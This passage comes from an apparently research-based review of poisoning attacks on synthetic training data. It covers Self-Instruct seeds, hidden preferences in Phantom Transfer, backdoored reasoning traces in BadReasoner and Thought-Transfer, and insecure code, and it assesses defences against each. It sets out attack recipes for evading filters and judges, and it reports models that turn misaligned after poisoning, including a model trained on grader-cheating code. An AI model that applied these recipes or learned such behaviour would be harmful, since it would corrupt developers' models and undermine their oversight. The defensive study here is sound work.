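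Models copy planted features from examples, in some cases often enough to sustain a loop, but the high copying rates come from examples designed to be copied. No one has tested whether a subtly biased seed would spread through Self-Instruct and change a student's behaviour.

### Which filters stop a bad seed's descendants

The similarity filter stops near-copies of a bad seed but lets through varied instructions that share a short payload. If two 16-word instructions have only a four-word payload in common, their ROUGE-L score is 0.25. The filter may even help a payload about an unusual subject, because few instructions in the pool resemble it, while new instructions about common tasks are more likely to resemble an existing one as the pool fills up.

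Length and keyword filters would rarely catch poisoned examples. Alpaca's script removes instructions that have three words or fewer, have more than 150 words, or contain any of a short list of words connected mainly with images, files and sound. All of its content checks, including the similarity test, apply to the instruction, so the script does not check the answer for a payload.

Quality filters are more likely to favour the payload. *A Survey on Responsible Generative AI* (2024) cites a proposal to find poisoned examples by having ChatGPT rate their quality, on the grounds that they are often badly written. But an attacker can polish a seed by having a second model rate each draft, as in Biased-Roots and *PoisonForge* (2026). Even a badly written seed may produce well-written examples, because a sound model writes them. Tests by Liang and colleagues showed that perplexity filters have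 the same weakness.

A quality filter may reject a larger share of a weak generator's clean examples than of its poisoned ones. One of the Self-Instruct researchers reviewed 200 generated examples and found that only 58% had an acceptable answer. If a filter kept only the acceptable answers but let through 90% of fluent answers to infected instructions, the relative pass rate would be 0.90/0.58, or about 1.55. With a copying rate of 30%, R would then rise from 0.6 to 0.93, close to the level at which an infection sustains itself.

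*SeRL* (2025) uses a less common filter that could work against some payloads. It samples several answers to each instruction and discards the instruction if the answers agree too much or too little. This would probably remove an instruction that always draws the same planted refusal, but not one that only biases the answers.

Developers can also check the seeds. A person can read 175 tasks in an afternoon, but not millions of web pages or code fragments. Developers could also record which seeds each request contained. Alpaca's script saves the ten existing instructions most similar to each new one, but not the three seeds shown to the model. With a record of those seeds, a developer could compare the roughly 890 examples generated from requests containing a suspect seed with the other 51,000, and delete the whole group if a phrase or opinion appeared unusually often in it. In a pipeline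 that reuses its own output, the developer would also have to trace later examples derived from that group.

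## Planted preferences that survive filtering and paraphrase

An attacker can plant a preference without leaving an obvious sign, such as a recurring phrase or opinion, that a developer could trace back to a seed. Each answer in the poisoned dataset looks normal by itself, but the student picks up the preference from slight tendencies across thousands of answers.

This kind of poisoning developed from subliminal learning, in which a student can pick up a love of owls from lists of numbers. Cloud and colleagues first reported the effect in 2025. *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the student in that earlier work chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Misaligned behaviour also passed through numbers. In these experiments the effect depended mainly on teacher and student sharing a base model, and it almost vanished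 when a Qwen student trained on a GPT teacher's data. An attacker would therefore have needed to know which model the victim planned to train.

### Hiding a preference in short answers

Andrew Draganov and colleagues removed most of that restriction in *Phantom Transfer*, which they published in February 2026 and revised in October. They replaced the numbers with answers to the 52,000 Alpaca prompts and prepared each dataset in three steps:

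1. A teacher, either Gemma-3-12B or GPT-4.1, answers the prompts. One instruction tells it to love a target, such as the United Kingdom, and to let that love colour its answers. Another tells it to use as few words as possible.
2. About 100 search patterns remove answers that mention the target or anything closely linked to it, such as "Parliament" or "sterling".
3. GPT-5.1-mini, which has a description of the attack and examples of what to look for, rates each remaining answer three times. The researchers discard the answer if any rating is above zero.

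The remaining data looks like a collection of brief answers. For instance, when asked to explain what an API is, the pro-UK teacher wrote "A software intermediary." The researchers also made clean control datasets by leaving out the instruction to love the target.

They then fine-tuned four students and asked each one 50 versions of a question about its favourite country, religion, president or historical leader. The table shows how often the students named the target. After training on clean data, no student named the target in more than 2% of answers.

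| Teacher | Target | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | Gemma-3-12B | OLMo-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | Catholicism | 80% | 66% | 62% | 42% |
| | Ronald Reagan | 84% | 76% | 92% | 74% |
| | Joseph Stalin | 16% | 65% | 18% | 2% |
| | United Kingdom | 44% | 46% | 34% | 10% |
| GPT-4.1 | Catholicism | 96% | 20% | 10% | 40% |
| | Ronald Reagan | 92% | 42% | 34% | 68% |
| | Joseph Stalin | 2% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
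| | United Kingdom | 90% | 62% | 10% | 28% |

The preference transferred between model families. Gemma's data worked about as well on GPT-4.1 as on Gemma. GPT-4.1's data had a much stronger effect on GPT-4.1 than on most other students, so a shared base model can still strengthen the transfer. The researchers suspect that GPT-4.1's pro-Stalin data failed because the model did not adopt the persona.

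An attacker couldn't easily predict the result for a new student or target. In three more students, all trained on Gemma's data, success ranged from 6% to 96%, while their clean controls stayed at zero. When the researchers tried 30 public figures as targets, the preference rose by more than 10 points for five of them in a Gemma student with 4 billion parameters, six in one with 12 billion and ten in one with 27 billion. The preference never changed for some figures, including Pablo Picasso and George Orwell.

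Poisoned students also did worse on tests. GPT-4.1 mini scored 56% on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, after training on Gemma's clean answers, but 23% to 36% after training on its poisoned ones. A developer without the clean version for comparison might attribute the low scores to the short answers.

Most of these experiments concern simple preferences, which are much less dangerous than a habit of writing insecure code or obeying harmful requests. There is some evidence that other traits can pass in a similar way. Training on 5,000 poisoned answers made a Llama 3.1 student claim to be conscious in 56% of answers, compared with 16% after clean training. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), removing every harmful action from an agent's training data did not prevent an increase in misaligned behaviour.

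### How much of the data has to be poisoned

In the main tests, the biased teacher generated every answer. This matches an attacker who publishes a whole dataset or controls the teacher, but not a contractor who slips in 25 bad examples. As described earlier, the attack's success depends on the share of examples that are poisoned rather than their number. A developer can therefore weaken it by adding clean data, but needs a large supply from a trusted source.

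Open-ended prompts also transferred the preference more effectively. The researchers had GPT-5.1-mini rate how many different good answers each Alpaca prompt allowed. A Gemma student trained on pro-Catholic answers to 5,000 of the most open-ended prompts named Catholicism more than 50% of the time, compared with less than 20% for 5,000 prompts from the middle of the range. A request for a story gives the teacher more room to express a preference than a question about arithmetic does. Poisoned answers to closed questions still had some effect, because adding them to the open-ended set produced a stronger preference than adding clean ones.

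A developer could take only closed questions from an outside dataset and have a trusted model answer the open-ended ones, which would probably weaken the attack without discarding the whole dataset.

The results may not hold for answers of normal length. In longer answers, the teacher's preference would have more places to appear, but a filter would also have more text in which to detect it.

### What filters and paraphrasing achieved

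The researchers tested their defences on Gemma's data. Some versions of the defences relied on information that no real developer would have, such as the attacker's target or a clean copy of the dataset. The last column averages the results over all four students and four targets.

| Defence | Poisoned examples caught | Target named afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Remove 10% of examples at random | – | 56% |
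| Unusual word frequencies | 4.1–5.1% | 52% |
| Word frequencies compared with a clean copy | 4.3–5.4% | 53% |
| AI judge without knowledge of the attack | 0.1–1.2% | 53% |
| AI judge that knows the target and method | 1.4–5.8% | 48% |
| Paraphrase every answer | – | 36% |

No filter caught more than 5.8% of the poisoned examples. The basic word-frequency filter and AI judge flagged 3.6% and 7.8% of clean examples respectively, so they did little better than chance, or worse. Both caught every poisoned example in a conventional backdoor dataset, so the filters themselves worked.

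The informed judge's failure is less surprising given that the same model had already screened the data three times with similar instructions, so the attacker had removed most of what it could detect. A different judge might have found more.

Paraphrasing worked best. The researchers call the reductions marginal, but for GPT-4.1 mini it cut mentions of Reagan to 24%, compared with 78% after random removal. In the same student, however, mentions of the UK were higher after paraphrasing (52%) than after random removal (36%). One example suggests that so much of the preference survives because paraphrasing can remove British vocabulary but preserves the teacher's choice of what to mention. Asked for things people forget when planning a party, the teacher listed ice, bin liners and extension cords. The paraphraser changed "bin liners" to "trash bags" but kept all three items.

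Four other filters turned each prompt and answer into a vector representing its meaning, then looked for unusual examples or clusters. GPT-4.1 mini still named the target between 30% and 82% of the time. Such methods usually look for a poisoned minority that stands out from clean data, but these datasets had no clean majority.

The researchers also trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma classifier on real poisoned examples for all four targets to label each answer as clean or as favouring a particular target. Its accuracy was only 30% to 40%, compared with 20% for random guessing. When GPT-4.1 mini was trained only on answers the classifier labelled clean, it never named Stalin. Its rate fell from 66% to 34% for Catholicism, from 76% to 56% for Reagan, and from 46% to 36% for the UK.

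Stalin was also the target the classifier recognised best, which suggests that individual answers do carry weak traces of the preference. But the filter left only 4,000 to 12,000 examples per target, so some of the improvement may have come from training on less data.

### Why the preference crosses model families

Researchers have proposed three explanations, and each favours a different defence.

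Choosing a teacher from another model family is not a reliable defence. Phantom Transfer works across families, and even number lists can pass on a weak preference between unrelated models. The original theory of subliminal learning implies that this defence would work well, because it relies on shared initialisation. In that theory, if a student starts from the same weights as its teacher, a small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves it towards the teacher.

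In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this with small models whose training histories they could compare. Among the Pythia students that ended up with a stronger preference than any control, the median gain was 35 points when teacher and student were the same model, but 0.8 points when they differed in both starting weights and the order of training data.

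Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn the same associations from their original training data. If several models connect the same wording and subjects with Britain, one can pass a liking for Britain to another through text that never mentions the country. The answers that the informed judge did catch fit this idea. The pro-UK teacher named tea and rain as two liquids, and wrote the equation of a line the way British schools teach it. The pro-Catholic teacher recommended *Silence*, a film about Jesuit missionaries. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) cites follow-up work in which AI judges and people could often identify the preference by reading the data.

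The remaining explanation is the steering vector that Blank and colleagues found in subliminal learning. It accounts well for transfer within one model, but predicts little transfer between families because each model represents concepts differently. In their tests, a vector from OLMo made that model worse at predicting number lists from a Qwen teacher with the same trait. Draganov and colleagues used steering vectors instead of instructions to create the teacher's preference. Although the teacher's answers openly praised the target and the researchers did not filter them, students usually named the target or something similar less than 20% of the time. Other ways of constructing the vectors might work better.

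Common associations can't explain everything either. Gisler and colleagues told GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal, had it paraphrase sentences, and discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning. They then trained a copy of GPT-4.1 nano on the rest. When the sentences were unrelated to animals, the student's preference for dolphins rose by 19 points and for eagles by 11, though there was little or no effect for three other animals. When the sentences insulted dolphins, the student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18 points. A neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same insults had no clear effect.

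Planted preferences may therefore reach a student by two routes, one that depends on meaning and works across model families, and another that depends on quirks shared by closely related models. Paraphrasing with a clean model from a different family may remove some of the teacher's quirks, but a paraphraser with its own hidden preference could add that preference to the data.

The developer's training method also affects how strongly a preference passes to the student. Feng and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains only a small set of added weights. After training on about 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a fully fine-tuned student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time, while a student with the smallest possible LoRA adapter did so 87% of the time. In their repeat of Phantom Transfer, LoRA also passed on every tested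 preference more strongly than full fine-tuning. Draganov and colleagues used LoRA for their open-weight students, so a developer who updates all the weights may face a weaker attack.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) concludes that the effect is specific to LoRA. Later results contradict this. Feng and colleagues produced the effect with full fine-tuning by using far more data, and Tang and colleagues produced it in a small Pythia model. Feng and colleagues also found that penalties meant to keep a student close to its original weights made the transfer stronger.

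### Looking at the whole dataset

Developers can sometimes detect a poisoned dataset from traces too weak to identify any single poisoned answer. Suppose a test flags 25% of clean answers and 30% of poisoned ones. Deleting the flagged answers would barely help. But in 10,000 answers, the test would flag about 2,500 if the answers were clean and 3,000 if they were poisoned. Chance alone would rarely move the clean figure by more than 100, so a developer who knew the normal rate would clearly see the difference.

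Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, built a detector on this principle. Let φ(a) be a vector that represents the meaning of answer a, and let r(q) be a clean model's answer to the same prompt q. The dataset's signature is:

signature = average over all examples of [ φ(a) − φ(r(q)) ]

The subtraction removes what any model would say in reply to the prompt, and the averaging cancels much of the random variation between answers. The researchers then list the 20 topics closest to the signature.

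With a clean version of the teacher for comparison, the best variant of this method listed a term related to the planted preference for 97% of datasets. It listed terms related to one of the other tested preferences 7% of the time. When the comparison used other models instead, the rates were 57% and 11%. The gap arises partly because models express the same preference differently. With a simpler word-based method, the pro-UK signature was close to "telly" and "bloke" for GPT-4.1, but to "Antiques" and "Vintage" for Gemma.

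This is much more promising than filtering, although the evidence comes from fully poisoned datasets with one preference each. The signature shows the subject of the preference but not whether the teacher's preference is for or against it, and it often identifies only a broad category, such as religion. That may be enough for a developer to reject the dataset or decide what to ask the finished student.

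### A preference that depends on the topic

Draganov and colleagues also made a version in which the student favours Catholicism mainly when a prompt is about Ronald Reagan. They instructed Gemma to love Reagan and had it rewrite the Alpaca prompts, then instructed it to love Catholicism and had it answer them. After filtering out references to both, they combined 25,000 of these examples with 25,000 clean ones.

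All four students named Catholicism more often when a question mentioned Reagan than when it mentioned robotics, jazz or no topic at all. Mentioning the United States had a similar but smaller effect, so the trigger was somewhat imprecise. The backdoor survived both paraphrasing and the informed judge. But the reverse version, in which Catholicism triggered a preference for Reagan, worked much less well.

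The researchers then audited the finished students. They asked general questions, such as what the model's favourite thing was, and had the open-weight models complete sentences about their loyalties. The table shows how often GPT-5 judged that something seemed wrong.

| Model | Always pro-Reagan: questions | Always pro-Reagan: completions | Topic-dependent: questions | Topic-dependent: completions |
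|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | – | 20% | – |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 100% | – | 10% | – |
| Gemma-3-12B | 100% | 60% | 80% | 50% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 100% | 100% | 0% | 10% |
| Unpoisoned Gemma-3 | 30% | 40% | 10% | 40% |

Simple questions exposed the unconditional preference every time, but also raised false alarms in 30% of the control tests. They mostly missed the topic-dependent version, because none of the questions mentioned Reagan. Gemma was an exception, with a detection rate of 80% against 10% for the control. Even for Gemma, GPT-5's explanations never mentioned Reagan or Catholicism, so a developer would have known that something was wrong but not what. The only control was a Gemma model, which makes the figures for the other three students harder to interpret.

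Petri, an automated tool that uses one model to question another, could not distinguish poisoned students from clean ones. Its default audits scored the poisoned students 6.2 to 7.8 out of 10 for needing attention and the control 6.4.

### Finding a preference in the weights

An auditor who can inspect a student's weights does not have to guess the right question. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, use the fact that a teacher's hidden preference affects all of its data in much the same way, while the skills it teaches vary from task to task. They train copies of one base model on several datasets from the same teacher and record how each copy's weights change. If m is the average change and S is a matrix that describes how the changes vary between datasets, the estimated direction of the preference is:

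u = S⁻¹m, scaled to length 1

Suppose a skill changes the weights by an average of 10 units with a variance of 25, while a preference changes them by an average of 1 unit with a variance of 0.01. If the two vary independently, the formula gives the skill a weight of 10/25 = 0.4 and the preference a weight of 1/0.01 = 100, so the smaller but more consistent change dominates. An auditor can amplify this change until the model starts mentioning the preference in unrelated conversations, then remove the change from the student.

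Egan and colleagues recovered animal preferences this way without knowing what they were looking for, and removed them with almost no loss of performance. The method needs several varied datasets from the suspect teacher, and they tested it on a teacher and students that shared a base model. It always returns a direction, even if the teacher has no hidden preference, so the auditor has to check what that direction does.

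In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) use a "weight lens" that requires only one trained student to look for a hidden trait. It identified the trait of nearly every student that had learned from number lists.

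## Poisoned reasoning traces

A reasoning trace is the text in which a model works through a problem before giving its final answer. Developers often teach a model to reason by fine-tuning it on questions, traces and answers written by a stronger model, and many download these datasets instead of making their own. An attacker who publishes such a dataset can hide a payload in the traces, which people seldom read.

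Reasoning traces are often 4,096 to 20,000 tokens long, according to *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated* (Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025). Normal traces contain false starts and detours, so an odd passage doesn't stand out. The final answer is much easier to check, but a correct answer can follow a faulty trace. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), researchers trained a model on artificial school maths problems and checked whether the steps in each trace were valid. Every training trace was valid, but the model's own trace was invalid for 0.5% of its correct answers on problems with 15 operations, and for 31.6% on problems with 23.

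Students also copy irrelevant material. When the researchers trained a model on traces with unneeded steps, only 40% of its own traces were free of such steps, compared with 99.9% after normal training. In *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), training a Llama student on a Qwen-based teacher's traces also increased the overlap between the sentences the two models focused on.

### Triggers that change how a model reasons

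The first attacks of this kind used ordinary triggers. In *BoT*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) added a trigger to 200 questions, deleted the reasoning traces and kept the original answers. They then fine-tuned five open-weight reasoning models on these examples and 200 normal ones. When the trigger was present, the models skipped their reasoning 93% to 98% of the time. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model solved 93% without the trigger and 25% with it.

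The researchers planted no wrong answers. The models failed because they couldn't solve hard problems without writing out the steps, and the trigger made little difference on the easiest problems. Deleting the trace also defeats any defence that looks for errors in it, as *Rethinking Reasoning* (2025) points out. But BoT worked best when half the examples had no trace. A developer could hardly miss that in a downloaded dataset, so BoT suits an attacker who publishes a finished model.

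Yi, Fei and colleagues (2025), in *BadReasoner*, made traces longer instead. They put a trigger word in the question once or twice and had a language model add the same number of needless checks to a correct solution. On MATH-500 problems, a fine-tuned version of the 32-billion-parameter model QwQ produced an average of 269 tokens without the trigger, 759 with one and 891 with two. An attacker could use this to increase a victim's computing bill.

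The trigger also raised the fine-tuned QwQ's accuracy from 49% to 78%, which makes the result less alarming. Before fine-tuning, QwQ scored 91% in Zhu and colleagues' tests and wrote about 1,900 tokens per answer on a different set of prompts. Fine-tuning on short traces probably damaged its reasoning, and the trigger restored some of it.

Other attacks plant wrong answers as well. *ShadowCoT* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) combined a trigger with flawed reasoning and a wrong answer. Up to 94.4% of the answers to triggered questions were wrong, but this figure overstates the trigger's effect because it includes questions the model would have got wrong anyway. The attack also swaps some of the model's internal components when the trigger appears and disturbs its activations as it writes. A student trained only on the poisoned text would lack those changes. A later attack, *DecepChain* (2025),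 trains a model on its own mistakes and then uses reinforcement learning to make the faulty reasoning read smoothly.

### Why correct answers weaken the poison

A developer who checks answers would catch the wrong ones in ShadowCoT's data, so Foerster and colleagues poisoned only the traces and left the questions and answers unchanged. Their trigger was the problem itself, however a user worded it. A poisoned trace starts solving one problem, states that it is equivalent to another, and solves that one instead. The example still ends with the correct answer to the original problem. Each example links two problems, and the researchers hoped the model would chain these links together.

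The researchers added poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones and fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. With 60 poisoned examples, 10% of test traces ended on the wrong problem and 3% of final answers addressed it. With 210, the figures were 64% and 14%. Chains of more than one link were rare. The success rate for final answers rose to 19%, the highest in the main tests, when the researchers also put a string of random characters at the start of the training answers.

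The model explicitly questioned the false equivalence in only 17 of 680 outputs. More often, it finished the wrong problem in its trace, then returned to the right one when it began its answer. In the training data, a correct answer follows every poisoned trace, so the model learns to ignore the trace. When the researchers put a wrong answer after the last link in the chain, 84% of the model's answers to that problem were wrong, while the error rate for the other links stayed at about 14%.

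### Thought-Transfer

*Thought-Transfer* (Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues, January 2026) presents an attack that changes what the student tells users while leaving the correct answers unchanged. The attacker puts the payload in reasoning traces for one task, and it appears in the student's answers to another.

Let each training example consist of a question q, a trace c and an answer r. The attacker changes the traces of p examples out of m:

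D\* = { (qᵢ, cᵢ\*, rᵢ) for i = 1…p } ∪ { (qⱼ, cⱼ, rⱼ) for j = p+1…m }

A developer applies a training procedure A to this dataset and gets a model θ = A(D\*). The attacker's first aim is:

maximise over c₁\*…cₚ\* the average of f(r) over questions q in the target task, where θ writes a trace c for q and then an answer r

Here f(r) is 1 if the answer contains the payload and 0 if it doesn't. None of the training questions may come from the target task. The second aim is to maximise the model's average score on benchmark questions, so that developers will want to use the dataset.

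The attacker doesn't know A and can't solve this problem directly. Chaudhari and colleagues use a recipe instead:

1. Take a good public dataset and choose a few examples as carriers. In the main experiments these were ten organic chemistry problems from s1K, a set of 1,000 reasoning examples.
2. Have a reasoning model answer questions from the target task, with instructions to work in the payload naturally.
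3. Insert the resulting traces into the carriers' traces, leaving the carriers' questions and answers unchanged.

The researchers tried two ways of doing the last step, combining the two traces. Concatenation adds the second trace to the end of the first with a bridging sentence between them, which makes traces longer and changes the subject abruptly. In the merge method, a language model rewrites the two traces as one and looks for places where the payload might fit. One merged trace compares choosing a reagent carefully with protecting research data online, which leads to a remark about digital security.

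The target task therefore appears in the training text, though not in the training questions, because a concatenated trace contains a whole passage of reasoning about a target question, including the payload. The student trains directly on reasoning that recommends a product to someone asking about privacy, so it doesn't have to generalise that behaviour from chemistry alone. The Virus Infection Attack similarly hides poisoned statements in answers to unrelated questions.

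The table shows how often the payload appeared in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's answers to 100 questions from each target task. All the carriers were chemistry problems.

| Questions in the target task | Payload | Concatenated | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where to study organic chemistry | An invented textbook | 78.7% | 79.0% |
| Aromaticity, a property of some ring-shaped molecules | A false rule about which molecules have it | 34.3% | 43.0% |
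| Online privacy | A recommendation of one VPN service | – | 69.0% |
| Online privacy | A claim that VPNs give complete anonymity | – | 22.0% |

The original model never produced any of these payloads. The model with the textbook payload never mentioned the book in answers on other subjects, such as physics. The reported success rate of "over 70%" applies to the textbook and to a separate experiment on insecure code, while the VPN recommendation fell just short of that. The textbook result is also clearer evidence of poisoning, because a model can't recommend an invented book without being poisoned, but it might suggest a well-known VPN after ordinary reasoning training. A model trained on clean traces would therefore have been a better comparison than the original model.

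Ten poisoned traces thus had far more effect than the 210 that Foerster and colleagues used. The most likely reason is that nothing in the Thought-Transfer training data contradicts the payload. Foerster's training data included the correct answer to each poisoned problem, whereas no training answer in Thought-Transfer deals with study advice or privacy. Adding a recommendation to good advice also conflicts less with what a model already knows than a false rule does, which is how Chaudhari and colleagues explain the lower success of the false claims.

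### What changes the success rate

The attack's success rate rose from 0% with clean traces to more than 80% when 2% of the traces were poisoned. It also rose with model size, from 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, and with training time until about the third or fourth pass through the data.

Letting the model reason for longer didn't remove the payload. The model inserted the advertisement about 80% of the time, whatever the limit on its trace length. The false claim's success rate fell by 12% as the limit rose from 512 to 2,048 tokens, but recovered at 4,096 and above.

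Further training on clean data had almost no effect on the attack. The researchers fine-tuned a poisoned 14-billion-parameter model on an equal amount of clean data for three more passes, and the attack's success rate fell from 81% to 80%. The clean data presumably contained little about the target task, so the model had no examples of answering without the payload. When they mixed the new data with the original dataset, the success rate was 83%, unsurprisingly, since the mixture included the poisoned traces.

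Preference training did slightly better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) teaches a model to favour the better of two responses. The researchers applied it to a poisoned 3-billion-parameter model, using 10,000 examples of correct and incorrect maths reasoning. The attack's success rate fell from 60% to 56% after one pass and 51% after two, but with only 100 test questions, chance could account for this 9-point drop. The training also made the model much worse at maths, lowering its MATH-500 score from 63.8% to 51.2%.

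Diluting the poisoned data isn't a dependable remedy either. In *Homeopathic Learning*, adding clean examples strengthened the poison, but only when they were of the same kind as the poisoned ones. With general instruction data, the student almost never showed the planted behaviour.

A developer might later use a Thought-Transfer model as a teacher. A student trained only on the model's answers about other subjects would probably be clean, because those answers don't mention the textbook. The teacher's traces could be more dangerous, because it learned to bring up the textbook while solving chemistry problems, and the published success rates cover only final answers. A student trained on new chemistry traces from this model might acquire the payload the same way its teacher did.

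### The benchmark gain comes from the clean traces

Chaudhari and colleagues report that their attack improves benchmark scores by 10% to 15%, which they say gives developers a dangerous incentive to adopt the poisoned data. These figures are percentage points, measured against a model with no reasoning training. The proper comparison is with a model trained on the same dataset before poisoning. The researchers made that comparison when they varied the poisoning rate, and they call the poison's effect on benchmark scores marginal.

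Foerster and colleagues' results are directly comparable because they also fine-tuned on s1K and published scores for clean and poisoned models. The last row gives the average scores of their nine poisoned models. GPQA is the 198-question science exam described earlier, and AIME 2024 is a mathematics competition with 30 problems.

| Model | MATH-500 | GPQA | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 78.0% | 39.4% | 20.0% |
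| Qwen2.5-14B, Thought-Transfer (VPN recommendation) | 88.2% | 51.0% | 33.3% |
| Qwen 32B, original | 84.0% | 49.0% | 26.7% |
| Qwen 32B, clean traces | 89.0% | 54.0% | 43.3% |
| Qwen 32B, poisoned traces | 88.6% | 56.3% | 32.2% |

The clean and poisoned 32-billion-parameter models score about the same on MATH-500 and GPQA. The 11-point gap on AIME is about three problems, and scores can easily vary by that much between runs. Reasoning training improved all of these models, and the poison had no further effect that a developer could detect.

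Even in Thought-Transfer, the gain wasn't universal. The model with the false claim about VPNs improved by only 6 points on GPQA, and models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters scored worse after training than before. A developer using models this small might reject the dataset, but would have had the same reason to reject the clean version.

Benchmark scores would be a poor test of traces even with larger samples, because students can learn a lot from traces whose content is wrong. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025), a model trained only on traces that ended in wrong answers scored 63.1% on average, 3.2 points below one trained on correct traces. Corrupting 70% of the digits in the traces lowered the score by 4.3 points. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), a model trained on traces swapped at random between maze problems solved 95.4% of one type of maze, compared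 with 62.1% for a model trained on matching traces.

A developer who picks the dataset with the best score is therefore about as likely to pick a poisoned copy as the original. The attacker only has to copy a good dataset and alter one trace in a hundred. If the developer can find the original, comparing the two files would expose the altered traces.

### Checking the traces themselves

Chaudhari and colleagues tested two kinds of filter on 100 poisoned and 100 clean traces. One measured perplexity, and the other used Gemini 2.5 Pro to score each trace from 1 to 10 for logical consistency and check for irrelevant tangents. Foerster and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 to check their own data for inconsistencies.

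| Filter | Poisoned traces caught | Clean traces flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 15% | 18% |
| Gemini judge, strict threshold | 4% | 2% |
| Gemini judge, looser threshold, concatenated traces | 41% | 14% |
| Gemini judge, looser threshold, merged traces | 18% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1 judge, one of Foerster's problem sets | 64% | 44% |

The perplexity filter did slightly worse than random deletion. The looser Gemini threshold would be less useful in practice than its results suggest. In a dataset of 1,000 traces, ten of them merged traces containing poison, it would remove about 139 clean traces and only two poisoned ones. The poison was easier for the judge to detect when the payload concerned online privacy, because that topic has no obvious place in a chemistry problem.

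All the poisoned traces in the test were about organic chemistry, while the clean ones covered physics, mathematics, biology and crosswords. Differences between subjects could therefore have raised or lowered the filters' scores. Including clean chemistry traces would have made the comparison fairer.

A developer might do better to have a judge look for recommendations of any kind than for inconsistency in general. A trace for a chemistry problem is unlikely to need a recommendation for a book or an internet service. This check would catch the two advertisements but miss the false claims about aromaticity and anonymity.

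Newer work checks traces in smaller pieces. In *TraceGuard*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to judge whether each step follows from the question and the steps before it. The model achieved an F1 score of 93.5%, a measure that combines the share of bad traces caught with the share of flagged traces that are bad. F1 falls when bad traces are rare, so the score would probably be much lower on a dataset with 1% poison. They designed the model to screen the output of a deployed model, not a training set, and they exclude attacks that only pad the reasoning, as BadReasoner does.

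Another approach keeps a suspicious example but learns less from its worst parts. An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples*, compare two reference models, a safe one and one that they have deliberately trained on toxic data. If these give a token the probabilities a and b, the method in its simplest approximation multiplies the token's normal effect on training by:

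min(1, 2a / (a + b))

A token has its full effect on training if the safe and unsafe models assign it the same probability, and a fifth of that effect if the unsafe model's probability is nine times higher. This weighting preserved safety training when the researchers hid harmful questions and answers among ordinary maths problems. It would probably do nothing against Thought-Transfer, because safe and unsafe models should assign similar probabilities to the text of a textbook.

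Developers can also shorten or replace traces. *Diagnosing Harmful Continuation in Answer-Correct Long-CoT Training Traces* (2026) examines whether students learn better when developers cut everything after a trace reaches its conclusion. This cut would remove a concatenated payload, which comes after the solution, but not a merged one. More thoroughly, developers can keep the questions and have a trusted model write new traces. That would remove every Thought-Transfer payload, but it requires generating the whole dataset again and loses whatever the original teacher did better.

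Inspecting traces can't rule out poison that has no visible payload. Egan and colleagues used teachers with a hidden preference for an animal to write traces for school maths and common-sense questions. Students that started from the same base model as their teachers picked up the preference from both sets of traces.

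## Insecure code and hijacked coding agents

A student trained on a teacher's code may learn to write insecure programs because the teacher tends to write them, or because an attacker planted the flaws. Developers usually check generated code by running it to see whether it works, which removes few flaws of either kind. The danger is greater with coding agents, which run commands on a user's machine, because an attacker's payload can be an action instead of text.

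### Flaws that teachers write by habit

Code Alpaca applies Alpaca's method to programming. A model reads a few seed tasks and writes about 20,000 new ones with answers. OSS-Instruct gets more variety by starting each request from a fragment of public code, but the model still writes the solution. The security of the answers in both datasets depends mostly on how securely the teacher usually writes code, although with OSS-Instruct the teacher may also copy a flaw from the fragment.

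Those habits can be poor. In 2021, Pearce and colleagues found that GitHub Copilot wrote insecure code in about 40% of their test scenarios, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026). They had built the scenarios around well-known weaknesses, so the rate in everyday code was probably lower. In BaxBench, a 2025 benchmark in which models write the server side of web applications, researchers could exploit about half of the programs that worked correctly. Neither figure measures how common insecure code is in training datasets. Code Alpaca, for example, consists largely of short exercises. Many of them handle no untrusted input, so the teacher has little chance to write exploitable code.

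Students can learn insecure habits from another model's code if the flaws are common enough. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 Python answers, originally generated by Claude, that contained undisclosed security flaws. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks. It also gave misaligned answers, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time on a selected set of ordinary questions unrelated to programming. The original GPT-4o never did. This broader change did not occur when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, so the model seems to have learned from the deception as well as from the code. A normal dataset has a much smaller share of flaws, and most of them are accidental, so these results may not be typical.

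Removing only some of the bad examples could make matters worse. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) describe another case from the Homeopathic Learning experiments in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*. They trained a model on code that cheated its grading script, with a prompt that told the model to care only about passing. Under that prompt, the model gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, about as often as before training. When clean examples with a normal prompt made up 80% of the data, the rate under the cheating prompt rose to 16%, but the rate under a normal prompt didn't change.

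### Why insecure code passes its tests

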